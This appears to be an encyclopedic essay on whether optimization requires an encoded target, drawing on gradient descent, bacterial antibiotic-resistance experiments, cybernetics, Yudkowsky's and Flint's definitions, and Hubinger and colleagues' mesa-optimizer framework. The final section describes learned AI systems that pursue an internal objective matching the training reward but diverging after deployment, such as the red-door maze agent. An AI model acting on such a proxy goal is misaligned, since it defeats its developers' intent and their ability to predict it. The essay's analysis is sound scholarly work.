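# Optimization without representation: whether a process can optimize a target it never encodes

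## What it means to optimize and to encode a target

In mathematics and engineering, to optimize is to look for the option that makes some quantity, such as fuel use or financial return, as large or as small as possible. Biologists often apply the word to natural selection, the process by which heritable traits that help organisms reproduce become common, because its products, such as eyes, wings and enzymes, look like the results of a search for good designs. An engineer who optimizes an engine can usually point to a specification or a line of code that holds the goal, but natural selection seems to have no equivalent. Computer scientists, biologists and philosophers disagree about whether a process can optimize a target that it doesn't store anywhere, partly because they mean different things by "optimize" and "target".

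*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives a program of a few lines that finds the square root of two. It starts with the guess x = 1. On each pass it computes (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2, and then the slope of that function, 4x(x² − 2). It subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the guess and repeats until the slope is almost zero. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the second guess is 1.004, and later guesses rise gradually towards 1.414. The code defines the function it minimizes on a separate line and names it "objective".

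*Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* (Gross, Yelin and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which *Escherichia coli* spread across a large agar plate. The concentration of the antibiotic ampicillin rose in steps across the plate, starting at twice the dose that stops the ancestral strain. Within nine days, descendants had reached the strongest zone, and some tolerated more than 400 times as much ampicillin as the ancestor could. Every isolate that withstood more than 200 micrograms per millilitre had extra copies of *ampC*, a gene whose enzyme breaks ampicillin down, or a mutation in the DNA that controls how much of the enzyme the cell makes, or both. These changes increase production of the enzyme, but no part of the genome represents the target "become resistant", and nothing in the process checked cells against that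 target.

### Targets, and what it takes to encode one

*Optimization and Gradient Descent* (2023), a set of lecture slides from the University of Toronto, defines the task as finding θ* = arg min f(θ), the value of θ at which an objective function f is smallest, possibly under constraints. This definition specifies what a solution is, but not which processes in the world count as looking for one. The entry *Optimization* on the forum LessWrong gives a looser definition, which covers any process that systematically produces better solutions than the ones before. Its leading example is natural selection, with its "implicit preference" for better replicators. Everyone agrees that optimizing involves a target of some kind, but definitions differ on whether that target can be implicit. On an outcome definition, a process optimizes if it reliably moves towards the target, whatever its inner workings.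 On an internal definition, a system optimizes only if it searches for options that score well on an objective stored within it.

A target can be a set of states or a quantity. A thermostat's target is a state, a room at 20 degrees, and the dial stores that figure. Other targets are quantities to increase or decrease, with no stated end point. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) covers ways of driving a physical system to its best steady state, and gives as one reason for using them that they can run without a set-point, the reference value that an ordinary feedback loop follows. Such a controller can gradually lower a plant's running costs even though no one knows beforehand where the minimum lies. So a process that stores no end state may still store a target. This matters for evolution, because the serious candidate for selection's target is a quantity, fitness,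 and hardly anyone supposes that a blueprint of the wing existed before there were wings.

A process encodes a target if it has a physical part that stands for the target and it uses that part when it changes course. Flint's program shows why both conditions matter. Its "objective" line stands for the target, but the program never uses the number that line produces. If the 2 inside the line's bracket is changed to a 3, the guesses still settle on the square root of two, but if the same change is made in the slope formula, they settle on the square root of three. So if the running program encodes its target anywhere, it does so in the slope formula, and one could argue about whether a formula for a slope stands for a minimum or merely leads to it.

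Flint uses "retargetability" to mean how easily a tiny physical change can redirect a system. Changing a few memory cells will make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but generally no microscopic change to a ball in a valley will make it roll to a different spot. This suggests a rough test for encoding, which is to look for the smallest part that can be changed to redirect the process without otherwise breaking it. In the bacterial experiment, the obvious thing to change is the drug in the agar, which is not part of the bacteria.

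### Where a target can lie

Daniel Dennett reported a chess programmer's criticism of a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the program had this content. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) examines what could make such a remark true, and its answers also apply to any process with an apparent target.

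In the simplest case, a process stores its target in a part that it reads. A chess program, for example, might form the goal "deploy the queen" during a game, keep it in memory and use it to choose moves. Anyone who could inspect the memory would find the goal there.

Or the target might lie in how the whole process is built. Suppose the chess program considers its pieces in order of value, lowest first, and moves on to a more valuable piece only when it finds no acceptable move with the lesser ones. Suppose its scoring also favours aggressive moves, because the programmer had the middle and end of the game in mind. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program reaches the queen too soon, although it contains no goal about queens. The process can also depend on its surroundings. Cummins imagines directions to his house that consist only of left turns, right turns and counts of intersections.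 They lead to the house, but no one could work out its location from them without a map or a walk, because half of the information is in the streets. Similarly, good opponents might, just by playing well, lead a program to bring its queen out early when it has only some poor tactics for controlling the centre.

Cummins uses a strict standard for encoding. Even if a chess program contained the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", he would say that the machine executes this rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching. The machine does represent the position on the board, which it stores, updates and reasons from. By that standard, the square-root program represents its current guess but only executes its slope formula, so the contrast between the program and the bacteria looks less sharp than it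 did at first. Someone with a looser standard could reply that an instruction is encoded simply because it is a physical part that the process consults. Some of the disagreement about selection depends on how strictly one interprets "stands for".

Finally, the target may lie only in an observer's description. According to *Analytic Investigations of Random Search Strategies for Parameter Optimization*, one can regard every dynamical process in physics as finding the optimum of a quantity called the action. A free point mass, for instance, takes the shortest way between two points. This description is accurate, but it gives no reason to think that a drifting pebble contains a target, and if such a description were enough for optimizing, everything would optimize. The square-root program is a similar case on a small scale. If it starts from −1 instead of 1, it settles on −1.414, which makes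 (x² − 2)² exactly as small. The programmer intended the positive root and chose the starting point accordingly, but the formula doesn't specify which root to find.

### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection requires three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 and restated in 1978: individuals in a population vary, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives Darwin's example of wolves. Those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more young, who inherit the long legs. After many generations, most wolves have long legs. On Darwin's account, the same process, repeated with one small variation after another, can turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

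Authors use "selection" either for this whole cycle, including inheritance, or only for the step in which traits affect reproduction. Formal work tends to use the narrower sense. The Price equation, for example, divides the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission.

The source of the variants also bears on whether anything in the process looks ahead. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück asked whether contact with a virus makes bacteria resistant, or whether resistant mutants are already present and survive when the virus kills the others. They grew small cultures separately and exposed each to the virus only at the end. If contact caused resistance, the cultures should have contained similar numbers of resistant cells. If mutations arose earlier, at random times, the numbers should have varied widely, because a mutant that arises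 in the first of ten doublings leaves hundreds of descendants, while one that arises after the eighth leaves four.

The numbers did differ enormously. Greenspan and Kukan (2024) recount in *Historical Highlight* that the most common result was a culture with no resistant cells at all, while one or a few cultures had hundreds. The variance between cultures ranged from about 41 to about 3,500, compared with at most 27 among repeated samples from a single large culture. *Microfluidic Ecology Unravels the Genetic and Ecological Drivers of T4r Bacteriophage Resistance* reports that Holmes and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that they rule out resistance that arises only on contact with the virus, but fit a mixture of spontaneous and induced mutation as well as spontaneous mutation alone. This conclusion is a little weaker than the textbook version. Selection can evidently work on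 variation that arises without regard to need, but the experiment does not establish that all variation arises that way.

Fitness here means a count of offspring or, in some theories, of gene copies. An individual's realized fitness is the number of offspring it actually leaves. Its expected fitness is the average number its traits and surroundings dispose it to leave, Σ P(n)·n, where P(n) is the probability of leaving n offspring. If lightning kills a fast, healthy wolf before it breeds, its realized fitness is zero, but its expected fitness is unchanged.

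Even the expected number of offspring doesn't reliably predict which type will spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* takes an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which one organism leaves two offspring every year and another leaves one and three in alternate years. Both average two. But numbers of descendants multiply, so if each parent dies after breeding, the steady type has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants after ten years and the fluctuating type has 3⁵ = 243. Brandon therefore added a correction for variance, whose form depends on the case. "Fitness" names a family of related quantities, so a claim that selection raises fitness is unclear unless it specifies which one.

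### What a genome holds

A genome can contain information without containing the goal. Another example from Cummins illustrates the difference. A novice who repairs appliances has the goal of starting a machine and the belief that an unplugged machine will not start, and infers from these that it would be sensible to check the plug. An expert skips the reasoning and follows a ready-made rule to check the plug if the machine doesn't start. The goal is a target, the belief is part of a model of the surroundings, and the rule is a solution. A system that has only the rule can behave sensibly without the goal or the belief, though it will make different mistakes from the novice.

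A genome plausibly holds solutions in this sense. One is the extra copies of *ampC*, which are there because cells that had them kept dividing where others stopped. Gross and colleagues also deleted *ampC* and grew the strain without it beside the normal one on a fresh gradient. Within about 15 days, both had reached a zone with 1,500 micrograms per millilitre. The strain without *ampC* got no further, while the normal strain went on to 5,250. Lacking its main route to resistance, the strain without *ampC* had reached 1,500 by accumulating mutations in genes for pumps, membrane pores and regulators. The two strains reached the same end by different means, which is one of the better reasons for speaking of a target at all. Still, the explanation requires only the drug, a very large population and differences in which cells divide, not a part of either strain that represents their common end.

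"Resistance" may also be the wrong name for that end. *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, which introduced this kind of plate, reports that the most resistant mutants do not always lead the advance. Presumably a cell does well on the plate by reaching fresh agar early with just enough resistance to grow there. If so, "becoming resistant" is partly the experimenter's summary.

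Models are a harder case. Greenspan and Kukan cite an estimate that about half of bacteria have CRISPR-Cas systems, which can insert fragments of a virus's DNA into the cell's genome and use them to recognize the virus later. Such a fragment corresponds to something in the cell's surroundings, and the cell uses it, so it is closer to a model than an extra copy of *ampC* is. But it does not represent survival, offspring, or anything else one might propose as the target of selection.

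If genomes contain solutions, and perhaps parts of a model, but not the target, we still need to ask whether optimizing requires an encoded target and, if it doesn't, what selection optimizes.

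## Optimization defined by outcomes

People often recognize optimization without knowing how it works. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) asks the reader to imagine watching farmers without understanding what they are doing. The farmers read a manual, drive to a shop and bring back an oddly shaped piece of metal. None of this looks remarkable until a huge quantity of corn comes up nearby. The onlooker never learns that a tractor had broken down, but can tell from the corn that somebody was steering events. Altair treats evolution as a similar case, because it has no written target or central part, yet plainly differs from the ordinary chemistry on a planet's surface. The basic argument for defining optimization by outcomes is that if results are good enough evidence of it when we can't see inside a process, it seems arbitrary to stop calling the process optimization once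 we look inside and find no stored goal.

### Purpose as a pattern of behaviour

An early version of this idea appears in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), in which the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed to study purpose by relating what an object does to what acts on it, ignoring what it is made of. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not because its hands move towards no final condition, even though its maker had a purpose. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, where the remaining distance from the goal is used to correct the next movement.

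This definition has trouble with absent goals. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that a cat may crouch in front of an empty mousehole. The cat seems to be after a mouse, but there is no mouse for it to reach any relation to. The natural explanation is that something in the cat stands for one. The phrase "one can interpret" also leaves a lot to the observer's judgment.

Gerd Sommerhoff tried to remove the observer in *Analytical Biology* (1950), with a condition he called directive correlation. When a gun tracks an aeroplane, for example, the aeroplane's position at one moment affects both where it will be a second later and where the gun will then point. Aim and position are directively correlated with respect to a hit if the shell hits and if, had the aeroplane started elsewhere within some range, the gun would have pointed elsewhere and still hit. The old aim must also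 miss the aeroplane in its new position, or the gun would not have needed to adjust. Whether all this holds is a matter of physics, and testing it requires working out what would have happened under other conditions.

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, put similar ideas into terms that philosophers of biology still use. A goal-directed system is plastic if it can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if it keeps to the goal when something disturbs it. Nagel held that a goal-directed system has both properties. In one of his examples, the share of water in human blood stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys remove any excess and other tissues make up any shortage. He also required that the variables responsible for the result be independent of one another, in order to exclude systems such as a pendulum, which returns to rest from many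 starting points. The displacement of a pendulum determines the force that pulls it back, whereas nothing in basic physics ties the activity of a kidney to how much water is in the blood.

Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea, in *An Externalist Teleology* (2021), keep plasticity and persistence as the marks of goal-directedness and argue that both are produced by a larger field surrounding the system. A bacterium swimming towards food follows a chemical gradient, and if a current knocks it off course, the gradient can redirect it from its new position. The bacterium needs suitable machinery, but the direction comes from outside. This account suits a process with no encoded target fairly well. On the agar plate that Gross and colleagues used, the drug gradient would be the obvious field. The machinery must still be important, though, because a grain of sand in the same gradient would not move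 in any particular direction.

### Optimization power

None of these accounts provides a way to measure how much optimization has taken place. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, does. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from worse to better, and a measure of the space of outcomes, which can be a simple count if the space is finite. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one and divides by the total. This gives p, the chance that a random draw would do at least as well, and

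optimization power = −log₂ p, in bits.

The LessWrong entry *Optimization* gives 19.9 bits as the optimization power of a result that only one random try in a million would match or beat. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. For example, a stretch of DNA ten bases long has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. If exactly one makes an enzyme work best, a process that finds it has shown 20 bits of optimization power. If sixteen tie for best, a process that finds one of them has shown 16 bits.

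The formula contains a ranking, but the process doesn't have to store one. Yudkowsky can therefore call evolution an optimization process without supposing that it has a mind. If we rank arrangements of matter by how well they replicate, organisms rank extremely high, and shuffling the same atoms at random would almost never produce anything that replicates as well. He denies that evolution has a mind partly because of what it produces. In *An Alien God* (2007) he observed that foxes seem well designed to catch rabbits and rabbits to escape foxes, which would be strange if one designer with one purpose had made both. It is less strange if genes in each species spread whenever they help to get themselves copied.

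Someone who chooses the ranking after seeing the outcome can credit a coin with 30 bits of optimization for any run of 30 flips, since each particular run had a chance of about one in a billion. Yudkowsky's answer is that calling a process an optimizer is justified only if describing its preferences and power shortens the whole account of what one goes on to observe, even after counting the length of that description. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" is shorter than any description that attributes a preference to the coin. Describing a process as an optimizer is useful when disturbances make the intermediate steps hard to predict but leave a narrow outcome predictable. The ampicillin experiment fits this fairly well. One could have correctly predicted that the strain without *ampC* would also become more resistant, without knowing which other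 genes would mutate.

The baseline is harder to choose. Suppose the ancestor already had nine of the ten bases right. One of its 30 possible single-base changes gives the best sequence, so against a baseline of one random mutation, the same result scores log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, instead of 20. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this choice explicit by including a default distribution, which describes what one would expect if nobody acted or if somebody took a default action. For natural selection, the default might be mutation without differences in reproduction, or atoms thrown together at random. These defaults give very different numbers, so a claim about evolution's optimization power means little unless it specifies which one is used.

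The measure also ignores how many tries a process needed. Someone who draws a million outcomes at random and keeps the best has about a 63 per cent chance of reaching 19.9 bits. Readers raised this soon after the post appeared. It seems to be a limit on what the measure covers rather than a mistake, because Yudkowsky treats efficiency separately and defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains. A process that succeeds through an enormous number of trials can therefore have a lot of optimization power and hardly any intelligence.

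### Systems that return to their course

Flint's definition depends on recovery instead of improbability. An optimizing system has a set of target configurations and a larger set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction. The system tends to move from anywhere in the basin into the target set, and it still tends toward the same target set when something disturbs it on the way. A configuration is a complete arrangement of the system's parts, and the system is everything involved, including the builders and bricks in construction, or the computer and the number it stores in a calculation. Flint therefore doesn't have to identify an agent and its preferences first. He acknowledges that mathematicians who study dynamical systems would call the target set an attractor.

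If someone overwrites the current guess in his program for the square root of two while it is running, the program recovers and still reaches a correct answer. For example, if the guess has reached 1.4 and someone replaces it with 3, the next guess is 2.916, and later guesses fall back towards 1.414. Most programs give a wrong answer or crash if someone changes a variable mid-calculation.

Flint's basin, which includes every number the computer can represent, is much too large for his step size. Each pass multiplies the guess x by 1 − 0.004(x² − 2). When x is above about 22.4, this factor is below −1, so the guess changes sign and grows in size. Starting from 30, the next guess is about −78 and the one after that about 1,800. At exactly zero, the slope is zero, so the program stops immediately with the wrong answer. The basin is therefore roughly the range from −22.4 to 22.4 without zero,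 and the target set has to include both the negative and the positive root. This doesn't damage the definition, since Flint himself stresses that every basin has an edge beyond which the system no longer moves toward its target.

A ball in a valley also qualifies. It can start anywhere on the slopes, and if someone pushes it on the way down, it still ends at the bottom. But it withstands few kinds of disturbance. If the ball were turned into a cube, or a barrier were put across the slope, it would stop short. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together are more robust. Flint uses "robustness" to mean the number of ways one can disturb a system, and how severely, without changing where it tends to go. The robot also adds weaknesses, since changing one bit in its memory might disable it. Flint places the ball alone and the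 ball with the robot on a continuous scale, with no line separating mere physics from optimization.

Billiard balls rolling about a table are not an optimizing system. If you move one a few inches, they come to rest in a different arrangement, with no tendency to recover the old one. A satellite is less chaotic, but it is not an optimizing system either, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it stays there.

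Flint's most instructive example is a tree in a sealed region a hundred metres on each side, with soil below and air above. Nearly all possible arrangements of the atoms in that region are just gas. A tiny fraction contain a living tree, and the target set is the still smaller fraction in which the tree has grown as large as its biology and surroundings allow. The basin includes every stage of growth from a seed in the ground upwards. If someone shifts the soil, strips leaves or cuts off branches, the tree will still grow, but its full-grown shape will be different. Even if someone cuts through the trunk, the tree may sprout again from the base.

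Flint thinks that the question of which part of the tree does the optimizing has no answer. When a robot moves a vase, one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on, and he calls this separation duality. The tree has very little of it. Its DNA is a poor candidate for the optimizing part, because every cell has a copy, altering a few copies changes almost nothing, and DNA does nothing without the cell around it. Natural selection is also a poor candidate, since it may explain how such a seed came to exist but doesn't drive this one tree's growth. Flint compares looking for the optimizing part to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

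Flint responds similarly to the worry that a tree has no intention of growing tall. He suggests that people expect a central mind with central intentions because they picture themselves that way. Most optimizing systems have no such mind, and human minds are less centralized than they seem. Flint acknowledges that this explains the worry more than it refutes it. He sets aside whether optimization requires intentions and works within his definition, which the tree meets.

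Encoding still matters in Flint's scheme because it affects retargetability, the ease of redirecting a system by a tiny change, which the robot has and the ball lacks. The tree is in between, because making it grow leaves of another shape would require changing the genetic code in all its cells at once. An optimizing system therefore doesn't need a stored goal, but having one distinguishes it from optimizing systems that don't. A crew that builds a house from a blueprint and a seed that grows into an oak both qualify, and the scheme still allows us to distinguish between them.

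### Which attractors count

The most common complaint about this definition is that it counts far too many systems as optimizers. A metal bar, for example, moves towards an even temperature from almost any initial pattern of temperatures, and it evens out again if someone holds a match to the middle. In one respect it is even more robust than a computer, because it still conducts heat after losing a small piece, whereas a computer that loses a small piece of its circuitry may stop working altogether. A reader asked Flint whether placing a black hole in a galaxy would create a system that optimizes for a bigger black hole. He agreed that it would, in much the same way that a ball rolling downhill is an optimizing system, and added that his definition was therefore not yet a good account of agency.

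Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, takes the same position. Its page *Defining optimization* accepts that systems with attractors are optimizers, though boring ones, and reserves the word "agents" for the more interesting class. This is consistent, but it weakens the claim that selection optimizes. If selection optimizes only in the sense that the bar does, hardly anyone would have denied the claim, and it would not explain why an eye looks like the result of a search for good designs and an evenly warm bar doesn't.

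Some critics would therefore add a condition. One proposal is to require learning, meaning that an agent can steer many different environments towards its goal without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. The critic argued that without such a requirement, a pandemic and a runaway greenhouse effect would count as dangerous optimizers alongside machines, although they need entirely different remedies. Nagel's independence condition would also exclude the bar, because the temperature differences along it determine how the heat flows. The square-root program would probably pass, since the memory cell that holds the slope could physically hold any number. But the ball in the valley and the pendulum would both fail, so adopting this condition means giving up the lower end of Flint's continuous scale.

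Flint himself excludes some cases by requiring that the target set be small compared with the basin. He applies this requirement to the universe as a whole, which moves towards maximum disorder. Nearly all possible arrangements are disordered, so the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system. The requirement also excludes the bottle cap, a well-known counterexample to other definitions. Whether it excludes the metal bar depends on how one describes the bar. If the description is a temperature pattern, the even one is a single possibility out of a vast number, and the bar seems to be a strong optimizer. But the overwhelming majority of arrangements of the bar's atoms amount to an even temperature, so under a description by atoms the bar is as weak an optimizer as the universe.

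Counting atomic arrangements also causes problems when the definition is applied to living things. When a mushroom grows in a sealed box of soil, air and fungal spores, disorder in the box as a whole increases, so more atomic arrangements fit the final state than the initial one. By that measure, no closed physical system moves into a smaller set of states. Flint suggests assuming an outside source of power, or asking only about behaviour up to a stated time. These refinements deal with the fact that every tree in a sealed container eventually dies and decays, but they don't explain why we should count mushrooms instead of atoms. The practical answer is that we care about mushrooms, which makes the definition depend on an observer again.

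One can also inflate the numbers on purpose. A program that sets an 8-bit variable to zero takes 256 possible states to one. With a 64-bit variable, the same trivial instruction takes about 18 billion billion states to one. The boundary between a system and its disturbances is also not always obvious. A colleague of one of Flint's readers pointed out that a satellite in low orbit does have a target, because atmospheric drag brings it down to the ground as wreckage. If it has thrusters that correct its orbit, one can equally well treat the orbit as the target and drag as the disturbance, or the wreckage as the target and the thrusters as the disturbance.

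One could require the simplest adequate description of the states, but two people may disagree about what is simple. It seems fairer to treat "optimizing", on Flint's definition, as a relation between a system, a description and a target, much as speed is relative to a frame of reference. Comparisons within one description can then be objective. For example, the ball with the robot is more robust than the ball alone under any reasonable description of valleys. But we can't expect a single ranking that covers trees, satellites and populations of bacteria.

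### Direct solutions and open-ended goals

Other objections are that the definition is too narrow. To find the x that makes (x − 3)² smallest, a program can work out the derivative, 2(x − 3), set it to zero and solve for x = 3. This looks like a clear case of optimization, yet it involves no series of improving guesses. The computer does still pass through a series of physical states, but if someone overwrites a number halfway through the algebra, the program will usually give a wrong answer, so it lacks the recovery that Flint requires. Some people reserve the word "optimize" for stepwise improvement and say that such a program maximizes instead. Yudkowsky's measure avoids the problem because it depends only on how good the answer is. The objection matters little for natural selection, which does proceed step by step, but it suggests that not all optimization involves recovery.

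Goals without a final state are more directly relevant to selection, because fitness is a quantity and not an end state. Someone who aims to travel as fast as possible has no target set, because there is always a higher speed to aim for. The same problem arises in Flint's own example of a person who works to make money, where he noted that a bank balance has no upper limit. Even with a definite target set, the definition's phrase "moves towards" requires some way to tell whether a system outside the set is getting closer to it.

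An obvious repair is to replace the target set with an ordering of states from worse to better, and to ask whether the system reliably moves up. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another Dovetail page, develops this idea. Of any two different states, one ranks higher, and if a ranks below b and b below c, then a ranks below c. Flint was wary of this approach because, whatever a system does, one can write down an ordering that it climbs, so every system would optimize something. He found it "quite dicey" to insist on an ordering with a short description, and he didn't want to lose the idea of a system that gets back on track after a push. *Defining optimization* treats orderings and targets chosen after the fact as something a good definition must clear up, but not as a serious threat. Requiring the system to recover from a push does at least rule out the crudest of them. If someone declares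 that the final resting places of the billiard balls were the target, moving one ball in mid-roll is enough to refute the claim.

An ordering also does not specify when to compare outcomes. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (Bagiński, 2024) defines the best optimizer as the one that brings the world to the highest-ranked state at a chosen time, and notes that this time is a free parameter. If an episode has a fixed length, its last step is a natural choice, but an open-ended process has no last step. The choice of time can change which of Brandon's steady and fluctuating types of organism ranks higher by number of descendants. If the fluctuating type begins with its year of three offspring, it leads by three to two after one year and trails by three to four after two.

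More recent work asks what an outcome implies about the process behind it. The *Optimization* entry lists a post of December 2025, *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, about a theorem that the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2000. They treat control as a reduction in entropy, which is the uncertainty, in bits, about what state a system is in. The theorem states that

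ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I.

Here ΔH(closed) is the reduction a controller achieves when it can respond to the system's state, ΔH(open) is the largest reduction any fixed action could achieve, and I is the information, in bits, that the controller has about the initial state.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and a controller can only leave it or flip it. If the controller doesn't read the switch, it can't reduce the uncertainty, because flipping a random switch leaves it random. If it reads the switch and flips it only when it is at 1, the switch always ends at 0, and the controller has used one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty. But if the controller also has a lever that sets the switch to 0 from either position, it can pull the lever and remove the same bit without any information about the switch. Friction in the valley works like that lever, which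 is why the ball needs no model of the slope.

So a narrow outcome is evidence of information inside the process only if no blind mechanism would have produced it. Even then, the theorem requires information about the state of the system, which need not include the target. The controller that flips the switch stores the switch's position and follows a rule. On a strict standard like Cummins's, it executes the rule without representing 0 as a goal. As far as this result goes, a process can steer towards a target it never encodes, although it may have to pick up information about its surroundings to do so.

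One critic of Flint's essay responded to the problems with states and orderings more radically, by proposing to define optimization by the computation a system carries out. The critic's first attempt counted something as an optimizer if it plans towards a goal using abstractions. The critic noted that this definition excludes evolution and is therefore probably too narrow.

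## Optimization defined by an explicit objective

In 2018 the AI researcher Daniel Filan wanted a way to tell from a program's code whether it optimizes. He worried that programmers might train a neural network to control something without realizing that the network itself does some optimizing. Such a network might choose actions that score well on a measure that happened to agree with the programmers' reward during training but could have unwelcome results afterwards. Defining optimization by its outcomes is little help here, because the program has to act before there are outcomes to inspect, and Filan wanted to know beforehand whether to run it.

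### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan offered two counterexamples to the idea that a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. One is a lid screwed onto a bottle of water. Without the lid, or with a hole in it, the water would evaporate or spill, so the lid meets this definition. But the lid is a rigid object that just sits there, and the optimizing was done by the person who designed its shape to keep the water in. Filan admitted that this example was not very compelling, because on Yudkowsky's account "a rigid object" is a shorter description of the lid than any that gives it a preference. The lid doesn't count as an optimizer on Flint's account either.

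His other example is harder to dismiss in this way, because a liver is complicated and has no short description. It seems wrong to say that your liver optimizes your bank balance, since it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion, and your income depends on these only indirectly. Yet if your liver stopped working, you would soon stop earning and your balance would be far lower. It is also hard to think of anything the liver could do, given how the rest of your body works, that would make the balance much higher.

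One reply is to credit the liver with its nearer effect, on health. Without a limit, though, this reply makes everything a maximizer of exactly the physical effects it has. Another reply is to require that an optimizer sense the state of something, have at least two possible responses, and link what it senses to its responses in a way that tends to raise the quantity. The lid senses nothing and has only one response, while the liver senses the blood but not the bank account. Flint's requirement of recovery also rules out the liver as an optimizer of the bank balance, because it would do nothing to restore the balance if a thief emptied the account. So the two examples refute the simple comparison with a missing or random system, but not outcome definitions in general.

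Filan drew a stronger conclusion, that a good definition should refer to the algorithm a system runs. Gradient ascent, for example, counts as optimization because we can see that each of its steps improves the objective a little. A sceptic answered that a system seems to be an optimizer only to people who don't know how it works, much as bubbles in boiling water look alive to someone who doesn't know the physics. Filan replied that an optimization algorithm would still seem to him to optimize even if he fully understood it and could build it himself. This is a good reason to think that something about the mechanism matters, but it doesn't show that optimization requires a stored objective.

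### Search guided by a stored objective

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the definition of an optimizer that AI researchers cite most often among those based on a system's internal workings. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar options for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it physically carries out, not on its behaviour.

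Under this definition, the bottle cap is not an optimizer because it does not search. A neural network that labels images generally isn't one either. A training algorithm has optimized it to make few errors, but the network only turns pictures into labels. A planning program is an optimizer because it compares possible plans by a score. The training algorithm is one too, because it searches through possible settings of the network for those that reduce the error. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If training produces a network that does its own search, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and its objective the mesa-objective.

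They care about the stored objective because it helps predict what a system will do in new circumstances. Suppose a programmer trains an agent to find doors in mazes, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things will get the same score in every training maze. If the programmer moves them to mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, one agent will go to the doors and the other to the red objects. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their training scores, but anyone who could read their stored objectives could have.

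One can also try to infer an objective from behaviour alone, which Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective. But as with orderings of states, everything has one, even a brick. At worst, it scores whatever the system does as 1 and anything else as 0, which predicts nothing. The best argument for an internal definition is therefore that a stored objective guiding the search continues to affect what the system does when its surroundings change. Past outcomes may be a poor guide then, because they depended on the old surroundings as well as the system.

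But a system can carry a similar tendency into new settings without storing an objective. One critic pointed to a small network trained in an environment where an agent needs keys to open chests. The network learned to go to the nearest key, so it behaves like a system that maximizes keys, even though a network of this kind does no explicit search. A fixed habit can predict behaviour in a new setting as well as a goal can. The same critic doubted that people would qualify under the definition, since presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes one objective function for the rest to maximize. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. Finding a stored objective is useful, but that doesn't establish that only systems with one should count as optimizing.

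### Evolution as a base optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate the difference between the two levels. To a first approximation, they write, evolution selects organisms according to the objective function of inclusive genetic fitness, which includes an organism's effect on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. Plants mostly follow heuristics that evolution has selected, but human brains also search for ways to achieve goals such as finding food and company and avoiding pain. These goals can conflict with fitness, as when someone decides not to have children. They suggest that it would have been hard for evolution to produce people who cared about fitness directly. Early humans could not observe DNA, and a child who didn't mind pain would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

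The comparison to evolution doesn't fit the definition. The paper's glossary describes a base optimizer as a kind of optimizer, and an optimizer as a system with an internally represented objective. The usual way of training a network meets this condition, because the programmer writes down the quantity to reduce. But no part of a population of organisms holds a formula for inclusive fitness and uses it to score them. So either evolution isn't a base optimizer, or a base optimizer doesn't need to represent its objective.

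The paper's discussion of when mesa-optimizers are likely to appear has the same difficulty. It measures optimization in bits, as Yudkowsky does. A base optimizer has P bits to spend on N different environments, each of which requires its own policy. It can spend f(x) of them on building a system that can do x bits of searching for itself, and divide the rest among the environments. The paper assumes that it chooses the x that maximizes

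(P − f(x))/N + x,

the total optimization available in each environment.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search takes 20 bits to build. With ten environments, a system that does no searching gets 100 bits of tuning for each. A system that does 20 bits of searching gets 60 bits of tuning for each, plus the 20 from search, for a total of 80. With a hundred environments, the system without search gets 10 bits for each, while the one with search gets 6 plus 20, or 26. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and use it to suggest why plants have simple policies and animals with nervous systems have more complex ones. The arithmetic holds whether or not evolution stores an objective. Applying it to evolution requires only a ranking of policies and a process that narrows them down, which is much closer to an outcome definition of optimization than to the paper's own.

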